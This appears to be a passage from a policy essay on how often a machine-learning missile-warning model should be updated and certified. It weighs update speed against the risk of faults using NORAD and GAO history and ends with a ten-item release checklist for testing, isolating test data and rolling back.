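To compare the benefits with the risks, let c be the harm from lacking one type for a year and F the harm from a serious fault. Moving from annual to quarterly updates avoids 0.75c a year and adds about 0.03F, so it is worthwhile only if F is less than 25 times c. Faster certification avoids 2c a year. If hurried testing raised the chance of a fault from 1% to q, annual releases would still be better off with the faster process as long as

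(q − 0.01) F < 2c.

If F were 100 times c, quarterly releases would not be worthwhile, but faster certification would be as long as q stayed below 3%. F could well be that large, because a serious fault could affect every report, while a missing type affects only reports of that type, and satellites may still detect its launch.

### The case for slow updates and the case for fast ones

The case for updating slowly is stronger when judged by consequences. Operators have learned how the approved model behaves, including its mistakes, and each change makes some of that experience obsolete. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 and 1980 command posts held conferences merely because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor, which might then produce odd data. Slow updates also give analysts time to correct a wrong label or notice that a country has staged a test. In the meantime, the infrared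 satellites should still detect most new missiles as launches, and a model with an "unknown" category need not misidentify them.

One argument for faster updates is that a frozen model makes more errors as launches change. An opponent who knows that approval takes two years can work out how long a new weapon will remain unfamiliar to the model. In 1991, corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran the day after a Scud struck there. NORAD's slowness also caused problems, since its 427M computers had too little capacity and the command had to postpone 49 warning requirements indefinitely. Falcone recommends agile development, in which programmers make small, frequent changes, and Kapusta and colleagues say that the military must field AI faster than it has in the past.

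The history of the 427M system suggests that slow development isn't always careful. NORAD had planned to have the system working in 1976, but it was three years late when a test on it set off the 1979 alarm. GAO blamed the delays on fragmented management, with eight contractors and four contract offices, and on standard computers that did not suit the job. Delays of this kind did not make the system safer. GAO found no evidence that the rules for buying computers had caused either the delays or the false alarms. The alarms did not lead to a quick overhaul either. GAO (1985) found that the system still used incompatible computers four years after its 1981 review.

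The best course is to allow quick changes to library entries, under a plan approved in advance, but to change the weights rarely and after a long parallel run. Money for faster updates would be best spent on certification. Engineers could keep a permanent test set of recordings and simulated attacks and run it automatically on every candidate, so that examiners spend their time on the results instead of assembling the test. That could save months without dropping any checks, although someone would have to keep the test set current too.

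An urgent case, such as a new missile that appears during a war, needs its own procedure. Analysts could issue a provisional entry within days, mark it clearly as uncertified on the operators' screens, and set it to expire on a given date unless the board approves it. The system should be able to use the entry to suggest a name for a launch, but not to cancel or delay a warning.

### A release checklist

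A checklist can catch failures that have already happened or that engineers can foresee, but it cannot prove that a model will recognise an attack. The board should refuse any release that is missing an item on the checklist.

1. **A record of the change.** Engineers list every change to the data, labels, weights, thresholds and code, and show that they can rebuild the model from that record.
2. **Old types.** They replay the stored recordings of every older missile through both versions. They report results for each type separately and explain every launch that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.
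3. **New types.** They test on flights that they kept out of training, and give the number of flights with the result, since a few successes prove little.
4. **Withheld types.** They train copies of the model without one known missile at a time, then check how often each copy answers "unknown" for the missing type and what it calls the rest. This is the nearest available test of a weapon that nobody has seen.
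5. **Harmless launches.** They measure false alarms on recent rockets and wartime missiles, and look for several false alarms with one cause.
6. **Simulated attacks.** They include large and small attacks, short burns, unusual routes and late or missing radar reports. A second team should build some of the simulations, so that the model doesn't face only the assumptions it learned from.
7. **The whole chain.** On a separate copy of the system, they follow reports from the sensor data to the distant command post's display and confirm that nothing has altered them. The 1980 fault would have failed this test if the chip had misbehaved while they were watching, so the live system also needs a permanent check on outgoing messages.
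8. **Isolation of test data.** They mark all simulated data, and confirm that the live displays reject anything with that mark.
9. **Crew training.** Operators practise with the new version before it goes live. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews could handle a real attack that arrived just after a burst of false data, and a rehearsal should include that case.
10. **A way back.** The previous version stays installed and ready, with a named officer who can restore it and a measured time for doing so. SI 534-16 already allows theatre warning units to switch off their outgoing reports if a fault is producing false ones, but a strategic warning centre cannot go silent for long while engineers look for the cause.
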